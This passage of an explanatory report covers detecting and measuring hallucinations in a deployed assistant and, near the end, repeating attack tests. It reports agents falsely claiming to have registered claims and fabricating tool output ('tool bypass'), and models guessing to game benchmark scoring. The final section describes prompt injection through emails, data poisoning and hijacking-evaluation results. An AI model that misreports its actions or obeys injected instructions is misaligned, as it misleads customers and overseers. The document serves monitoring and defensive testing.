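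Search can catch a false claim even when the original passages support it, and it needs no access to the model. It is slower and more expensive than an entailment check, since at three claims per answer the insurer would have to run 60,000 searches a day. It is therefore better for checking a sample of replies after they are sent than for checking replies before customers see them.

The method fails when the search finds nothing relevant or finds a source with the same error. A web search for the insurer's flood excess might find an old brochure. The insurer would do better to search a register of current policies, kept separately from the assistant's index. This would catch the outdated figure of 250 euros, unless the register was also out of date.

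In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual passages and measured how much web search results helped five open Qwen3 models find them. On average, search made the models better at detecting, locating and correcting the errors, and it generally helped more than letting them reason at length. But stronger models gained little, and weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

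### Sampling several answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) prompts the model with the same question several times and measures how far the answers contradict one another, without needing a source or a search. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the idea is that a model gives more consistent answers on subjects it has learned.

Different wording does not always mean a different answer, however. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

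SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x)

where the sum runs over the groups c. P(c|x) is the total probability that the model gives to the sampled answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can use each group's share of the samples instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose the insurer asks its assistant ten times for the excess on a flood claim. Seven answers say 500 euros, two say 250 and one says there is no excess. The entropy is

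−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Each question gets a single score, so it would be the same whether the customer had received the right answer or one of the wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, reached 0.69. They withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. The result therefore applies to answers given without source passages, whereas the insurer's assistant answers from documents.

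The grouping can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Sampling also takes far more computing time than checking a single answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, timed detectors on a model with 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy with five extra answers took about 444 seconds per 100 questions, compared with 4.5 seconds for a method that uses the probabilities of the original answer. At that rate, semantic entropy would need about 25 hours on one graphics processor to check the insurer's daily traffic. The samples can run in parallel, so each customer need not wait long. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes using Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation.

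Sampling cannot expose a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues stated this limit, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from errors that varied. Across four open models and two sets of quiz questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. In larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so, so sampling misses a larger share of these models' errors.

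The insurer's outdated document would cause this kind of error. Each new sample would be based on the same passage and contain the same excess, so the entropy would be zero.

Long answers have a related problem, because a model that has made one false statement tends to build on it. If the assistant invents an emergency flood fund in its first sentence, its second may explain how to apply. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims, so the detector was weakest on most of the false claims.

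### Reading signals inside the model

As a model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is wrong. To build one, researchers collect answers that people or another model have labelled right or wrong, record a hidden state h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

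probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. After that, scoring a new answer takes only one weighted sum, which the system can compute before the customer sees the reply.

A probe requires access to the model's internals. The AI developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model have this access, but the insurer does not, because it rents its model through an API. It could instead run each finished answer through a separate open-weight model and apply the probe to that model. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the original model with one on a second model, which raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This works because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time.

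*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) showed that probes can also estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, although methods that used ten times as much computation were still more accurate.

The main doubt about probes is whether they detect errors or only recognise features of their training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark with three tasks. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged all the texts written from structured data and nothing else achieved an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading method based on internal signals, achieved 0.73 to 0.75 overall, but one version of it scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks.

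A simple probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on that dataset but 0.51, close to chance, on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar fall in F1, from about 0.72 on the benchmark used for training to 0.44 on others. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

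Tan and colleagues' probes transferred better. When trained on one set of quiz questions and tested on the other, they reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated ones. They probably transferred better because both sets consist of short factual questions and so differ less from each other than RAGTruth does from SQuAD. A probe trained on the insurer's ordinary traffic may therefore work well on that traffic but lose accuracy when customers begin to ask about something new. The insurer would need to test it again after every large shift in questions.

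### Sampling and internal signals compared

Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on the same answers across 17 datasets. The table gives AUROC for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. The last column gives the running time on a smaller model. SAPLMA and PRISM are probes.

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved passages | Summaries | Tool calls | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
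| Model states its confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 11 |
| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 444 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 4.6 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 4.8 |

Token probabilities did at least as well as sampling at about a hundredth of the cost. Semantic entropy did much worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and many of their tasks call for longer answers. Two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing, so almost every sample may form its own group whether or not the model is right.

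The probes lead partly because the researchers trained and tested them on different parts of the same datasets. Their lead also depends on the model. On answers from retrieved passages, PRISM scored 0.80 with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.60 with Qwen3-8B. On summaries, no detector scored above 0.70 with any of the four main models. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, produced the labels, so a detector that makes the same mistakes would appear more accurate than it is.

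The insurer's task most resembles answering from retrieved passages, for which the best AUROC in the table is 0.80. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC and 90% specificity has a sensitivity of about 46%. It would catch roughly 370 of the insurer's 800 wrong answers a day but also flag 1,920 good ones, so about five in six flags would be mistaken. Such a detector may be useful for choosing which answers staff should read first, but it is too inaccurate to block replies automatically.

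### Grading by an LLM judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the answer, a set of grading rules and usually the retrieved passages, and it returns a verdict with an explanation. The judge needs no training and no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Grading each answer takes one call to a language model, which may cost as much as generating the answer did. The system can hold the reply until the verdict arrives, which usually takes seconds, or send the reply immediately and have the judge grade it afterwards.

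A judge that is given the passages can check faithfulness much as an entailment model does, and it can combine information from several passages. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a human-labelled benchmark of answers from long documents. A basic LLM judge was competitive with specialised detectors, but all of them left ample room for improvement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes showing the judge hallucinations that people have already marked in other models' answers about the same article. The insurer could collect such examples for its most common policies.

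Without a source, the judge relies on what it learned in training. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of factual passages, half of which contained planted errors. They also tested the models on records of agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks through software tools. The judges could answer "uncertain" for half credit, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the accuracy of five models.

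| Judge | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Agent records, English | Agent records, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 84% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 78% | 72% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 63% | 72% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 69% | 66% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62% | 63% | 70% | 51% |

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but the models' scores on them correlated strongly with how well the models detected natural hallucinations. Newer, stronger models may do better. Training a judge for the task did not reliably help. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of examples, two Qwen3 models improved on the researchers' own test but got worse on outside tests of English text and agent records.

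A judge's random mistakes would partly cancel out over many answers, but a bias pushes the measured rate in one direction. On the Chinese agent records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50%, the same score a judge would get by giving the same verdict every time. Judges also differ in how often they answer "uncertain". Of 500 English passages about invented entities, GPT-5 mini called 93% hallucinated and was uncertain about the rest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called 7% hallucinated and was uncertain about 93%. Neither accepted any passage as true, but a monitor that counted only definite verdicts would have reported very different hallucination rates for the same text.

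A judge is also likely to share some errors with the model it grades. Qiu and colleagues found that models that hallucinate less in their own writing are better at locating hallucinated words in other text, which suggests that both tasks depend on the same knowledge. If the insurer uses the same model to write and to grade, the judge may fail to flag a misconception because it would have written the same thing. Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors rarely overlap is a reason to choose a judge from a different family of models.

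A judge may also favour longer answers, answers in its own style or, when it compares two, whichever comes first. Repeating the comparison with the order reversed exposes the order bias. To detect the other two biases, the insurer's staff can label a random sample of answers and compare the judge's mistakes on short and long answers, or on answers from different models. They can also use the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are needed to correct a measured rate for the judge's errors.

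### Agents and actions that never happened

If the insurer lets its assistant register claims, book repairs and send forms, the assistant may make false statements about its own actions. It may say "I have registered your claim" when it has not, and the customer may then wait weeks for a repair that nobody has ordered.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish three ways agents hallucinate. An agent may plan from an assumption it has no evidence for, such as that the customer has flood cover. It may use a tool wrongly, for instance by inventing a policy number. Or it may misread what a tool returns, for example by reading an excess of 500 euros as 50. A later step can treat the mistake as fact, so a detector has to find where the error began as well as detect it. The best judge on English records identified the first faulty step in 76% of the records that contained one.

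Long tasks also make false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of good steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 26% of faultless 30-step tasks. Specificity that would be excellent for single answers can therefore be too low for agents.

Results are better for individual tool calls. In Li and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 across the four main models, though the test data again resembled its training data. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) used LLM judges to assess agents' actions in context. All the judges were right more than 75% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 89.5% of the hallucinated actions.

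In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) describe a failure called tool bypass, in which an agent writes out what a tool might have returned instead of calling it. Their probe detected various kinds of faulty tool use with up to 86.4% accuracy while the model was still writing. A judge that reads only the agent's account could easily mistake the invented output for a real result, and an entailment check would pass any later claim that matched it.

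The deployer can often settle such cases without a statistical detector, because its own software receives the tool calls. A language model extracts each statement about an action from the reply, and ordinary code looks for a matching entry in the log. If the assistant says it has registered a claim and the claims system has no record of one, the statement is false. The look-up is quick, takes little compute, and doesn't depend on how confident the model was. The log must come from the software that carries out the actions, since an agent that can write to it could record actions that never happened.

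The check has to compare the content and result of each call with what the agent told the customer, because a matching entry doesn't prove that the agent described its action correctly. The call may have failed or contained the wrong policy number. An agent that used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search would pass a check that looked only for a browser call.

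## Estimating how often a running system hallucinates

The share of answers that a detector flags includes false alarms and omits the hallucinations it missed, so it is not the hallucination rate. To get a rate it can compare from month to month, the insurer has to count the same unit each time, have people check a well-chosen sample, and correct for the detector's mistakes.

### Claims, answers and conversations

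The insurer's assistant gets 4% of its answers wrong. If each conversation contains four answers and errors occur independently, about 15% of conversations contain a wrong answer. If errors cluster so strongly that every conversation is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the figure is 4%. The insurer can't convert between the per-answer and per-conversation error rates without knowing how its errors cluster.

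Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer can also change which model looks better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, in which a grading model with web access looked for factual errors. OpenAI's o3 made errors in a slightly smaller share of its claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its answers contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims contained an error and 4.8% of answers contained a major one. It made about 7.5 claims per answer, so if its errors were independent, 29% of its answers would have contained at least one. Most of its errors must therefore have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

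Rates from two reports by the same company may not be comparable either. According to Aigazine, a news site, the later system card for GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5 Thinking's hallucination rate as 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. The claim rate had fallen to a quarter of the earlier figure, while the answer rate had risen by half. OpenAI describes the two measurements in nearly the same words, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the grader or how it divides answers into claims.

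Repeated errors can also inflate a count. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 284 flagged hallucinations, but these included only 59 distinct entries, in answers to 39 questions.

### Choosing which answers to check

A simple random sample is the safest starting point, but it can waste effort. In the insurer's original mix of questions, 20% concern billing, and 12% of the answers to those are wrong. The rest concern claims and cover, and 2% of those answers are wrong. Billing therefore accounts for 60% of the errors, but only about 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers would be about billing.

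Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, samples each group at random, and weights each group's error rate by its share of traffic. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in a group is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share and p its error rate. The insurer would give billing 37% of the checks, which would make 1,000 checks as informative as about 1,230 random ones. Without the weights, the same checks would give an overall error rate of 5.7% instead of 4%. The weights have to reflect current traffic, or the estimate won't account for a shift towards billing.

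### Reviewers and severity

Human verdicts serve as the ground truth, but people also miss errors. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently read the same 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The measured defect rate would have been 19% with the first reviewer alone and 11% with the second alone.

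The two reviewers agreed on 90% of the conversations, but most conversations had no defect, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers would have agreed on 74% of the answers by chance, so kappa was 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. The insurer should therefore have two people read each sampled answer and resolve their differences. It should also use the same written rules every month.

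Reviewers tend to agree more when they have a clear reference. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* counted drug interactions absent from the package insert among the hallucinations, and reported kappa values of 0.86 and 0.81 in the two parts of the study. OpenAI's grading model agreed with people on only 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did. Even so, 25% disagreement is large compared with a measured error rate of 4.5%.

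A rate that counts every error equally also doesn't show how much harm the errors could do. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians grade errors in AI-drafted clinic notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). Of 356 notes, 41 (11.5%) contained a hallucination, but only 9 (2.5%) contained one graded 4 or 5. The study's quality score deducts 0.2 points for each grade of severity, which gives a severity-weighted hallucination rate of 6.1%.

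In that weighted rate, five errors of grade 1 count the same as one of grade 5, so the insurer should also report severe errors separately. Severe errors are rare, so the insurer will need a large sample to estimate their rate precisely. Nine cases in 356 are compatible with a true rate from 1.3% to 4.7%.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

Let r be the true share of bad answers and f the share that the detector flags. Flags come from bad answers that the detector catches and good answers that it flags by mistake:

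f = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose the insurer has a detector with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and it flags 6% of answers. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 3.9%. If the specificity is really 95%, the rate is 1.3%, and if it is 94%, the rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. Sensitivity matters less here. If it were 70%, the estimate would rise only to 4.5%.

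Few teams know a detector's specificity to within two percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge of similarity between review comments, which was right on 91 of 94 negative cases. Its measured specificity was therefore 97%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. If the insurer's detector had the same range, its 6% flag rate would be compatible with a hallucination rate anywhere from zero to about 6%.

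Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the detector in the confidence interval. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + r² s(1 − s)/m_bad + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/m_good] / (s + c − 1)²

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity, n the number of answers the detector has read, and m_bad and m_good the numbers of bad and good answers that people have labelled to test it. With 20,000 answers read, 100 bad answers labelled and 500 good ones, the insurer's 3.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the good answers, because nearly all the traffic is good and a small error in specificity affects all of it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to divide the remaining labels. The insurer would end up labelling about ten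 good answers for every bad one.

Changes in the rate are easier to estimate than its level if the detector's own error rates stay constant. If the flagged share rises from 6% to 7%, the true rate has risen by about 1.3 percentage points, whether the specificity is 97% or 95%. But a fall in specificity from 97% to 96% would raise the flagged share by almost as much, even if the answers had not changed.

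Such falls are likely when the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the correction's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when it graded answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large, a judge from another developer, also did much worse on the Gemma answers. When Fiedler used one model's figures to correct the results of both, a comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, Gemma 4's scores for the two models were close, at 0.67 and 0.64, so a judge that transfers well on one subject may not do so on another.

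The correction fails when a detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate. The automatic check on the coffee brand's assistant flagged none of 100 test conversations in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the check wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the judge's notes could never trigger a flag. The insurer can guard against this by regularly inserting answers it knows are wrong and confirming that they show up in the reported rate.

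The detector therefore needs revalidation whenever the model, the documents or the mix of questions changes, and at regular intervals in case a change goes unnoticed. An efficient way to do this is to use the flags as strata. Suppose the staff check 100 of the day's 1,200 flagged answers and find 52 wrong, then check 500 of the 18,800 unflagged ones and find 4 wrong. The estimated rate is

0.06 × 52% + 0.94 × 0.8% = 3.9%

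with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 600 answers chosen at random. Like prediction-powered estimation, this remains valid however poor the detector is. The same labels also give new estimates of its sensitivity (81%) and specificity (97%), though the sensitivity is uncertain because it rests on only four missed errors.

Checking only the flagged answers would show how often the verifier's flags were right, but not how many hallucinations it missed. In the cardiology study, 284 of 606 flags (47%) were true hallucinations, 235 were the verifier's own errors, and the rest were due to differences between sources or guideline versions.

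### Rates measured in use

Taylor and colleagues' clinic notes came from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and graded 356 of the 7,545 drafts. The physicians were volunteers, most graded fewer notes than the study requested, and they graded from memory, usually on the same day. The study had a separate category, "accidental inclusion", for real information that the software misattributed, which affected another 9.3% of notes. If a broader definition of hallucination included these errors, the rate could be as high as 21%.

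*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an experiment by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and judged 44% of those hallucinations significant. If errors occur independently, that rate means about 11% of eight-sentence notes contain at least one hallucination. This result may therefore be closer to the previous one than its much lower percentage suggests.

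*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a financial service in Korea that uses retrieved documents to answer questions. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives an overall hallucination rate of 21.9%. This estimate assumes that the inspected answers were typical of the flagged ones and that the other 1,305 answers contained no hallucinations. If 2% of those 1,305 did, the rate would be 23%.

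Hallucination rates can be far higher on benchmarks than on ordinary questions. The table combines results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* with those from the system card on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | ChatGPT prompts: claims with an error | ChatGPT prompts: answers with a major error | SimpleQA: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
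| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

The models could search the web for the ChatGPT prompts but not for SimpleQA, which explains part of the gap. SimpleQA also understated how much the models differed in use. On SimpleQA, o3 was wrong 1.15 times as often as gpt-5-thinking, but on ChatGPT prompts it gave 4.6 times as many answers with a major error.

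The start-up Oumi used benchmark questions to test a live system, Google's AI Overviews, which are the generated summaries above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on the SimpleQA benchmark for the New York Times. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Google objected that one AI had graded another, that the benchmark contains errors, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for (quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

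The objection about the questions is sound, so the figures don't estimate how often Google's users see a wrong summary. Grading errors would affect the error rates more than the trend. If the grader caught 90% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, the true error rates would have been 11.8% and 4.7% instead of the measured 15% and 9%, and the improvement would still be clear.

Simulated users are another imperfect substitute for real ones. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), assistants hallucinated significantly more often with people than with simulated users, both per conversation and per turn. People asked for more specific information, such as web addresses, that the assistant didn't have. However, participants judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, which may explain part of the difference.

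### Abstentions

A system can hallucinate less by declining to answer, but on many benchmarks it scores higher by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist partly because most evaluations reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so guessing beats abstaining only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would not remove the incentive to guess.

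The GPT-5 system card's SimpleQA results illustrate the problem.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The 26% error rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini also understates how often it was wrong when it answered, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for saying "I don't know" during training controls the trade-off between reducing wrong answers and preserving accuracy. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

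The insurer's rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of abstentions. Suppose that before an update the assistant referred 400 questions a day to a human agent and got 800 wrong, and that after the update it refers 6,000 and gets 500 wrong. Its wrong answers have fallen from 4% to 2.5% of all questions, but only from 4.1% to 3.6% of the questions it answers, and 5,600 more customers a day have to wait for a person. Staff should also check a sample of the referrals to see how many the assistant could have answered from the policy documents. Judging the assistant mainly by how many questions it resolves without staff creates the same incentive to guess as the benchmarks do.

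### Complaints, clicks and edits

Thumbs-down clicks cost nothing to collect, and the insurer can treat them as a detector with very low sensitivity. Suppose customers click thumbs-down on 5% of wrong answers and, perhaps because they dislike what their policy says, on 1% of right ones. The insurer would receive 232 clicks a day, only 40 of them for wrong answers. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the total would rise to 264. But if instead a price increase annoyed customers and they clicked on 1.2% of right answers, the total would rise to 270 with no change in accuracy.

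With these figures, the denominator of the correction is only 0.04, so an error of 0.2 percentage points in the specificity shifts the estimated hallucination rate by about five points. Customers also can't report a falsehood they believe, and they may be happier with a confidently worded but invented answer about flood cover than with a correct refusal.

A survey can show how many users have noticed hallucinations without showing how often they occur. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial of note-drafting software in outpatient clinics, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. If each had used the software for 100 notes, hallucinations in 0.6% of notes would be enough to produce that figure. With 10 notes each, the rate would have to be about 6%.

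How much users edit the output is no better as a measure of errors. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 notes they graded a perfect quality score, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes with editing data, probably to adjust the style. A decline in editing may mean that the drafts have improved or that physicians have stopped reading them carefully. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking heavily edited and unedited notes as a sign of changing vigilance, alongside direct ratings.

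User reports are more useful for finding errors than for counting them. Complaints exposed the faults in Claude in 2025 that Anthropic's own tests had missed, and a single well-documented complaint can reveal an outdated policy document. OpenAI builds tests from ChatGPT conversations in which users reported factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because the conversations are especially prone to hallucination. Testing on reported errors can also exaggerate an improvement. If the insurer retests a model on questions that drew complaints, and the model gets those questions wrong only some of the time, it will do better on the retest even if it hasn't changed.

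## Repeating attack tests after release

Complaints expose some hallucinations but few of the weaknesses an attacker could exploit, because most customers never attack the assistant and a fraudster who succeeds has no reason to report it. The insurer therefore has to attack its own system, or pay others to do so, and repeat the tests as attackers' methods improve.

### Kinds of attack

An altered input is an image, recording or text that someone has changed slightly so that a model misjudges it. If the insurer used a model to assess photographs of damaged cars, a fraudster might make pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice but that cause the model to rate a scratch as a write-off.

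In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's restrictions, whereas in prompt injection the attacker is usually an outsider who hides instructions in material the system will read, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded letter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that such an attacker does not need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every AI agent that summarises it.

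Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or malicious material where a developer will collect training data or among the documents a system searches. The damage may appear only when a customer raises a particular subject, and a test that doesn't cover that subject will miss it, so the insurer also has to control who can add documents to its index.

### How robustness falls while the model stays the same

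The insurer's assistant can become easier to attack even if nobody changes the model. Attackers find new methods and share them. The insurer may let the assistant read email attachments, which gives attackers another place to hide instructions, or let it change customers' bank details, which makes a successful attack more profitable. A fixed set of test attacks also becomes less informative over time, because developers train their models to resist the attacks they already know.

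The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured how much new attacks can change a test result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a public test framework. AgentDojo gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated office, travel, messaging or banking environment and places malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to these attacks.

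Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they had not been designed for. The test covered only one model, which newer ones have long since replaced, so the size of the increase may not apply elsewhere.

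A more recent model also scored worse when the test grew. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's September system card reports 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks may not explain the whole increase, because the later test also let Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model.

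### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two measures can differ greatly. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With safeguards against prompt injection in place, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 45% of the scenarios (18 of 40).

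The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate per submission would be 12.8%.

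An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But an average success rate of 1% could also mean that one scenario in a hundred is always vulnerable and the others never are. In that case, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 1% chance of success.

Real results fall between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The insurer should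 therefore measure the success rate after several numbers of attempts, because it can't calculate the later rates from the first.

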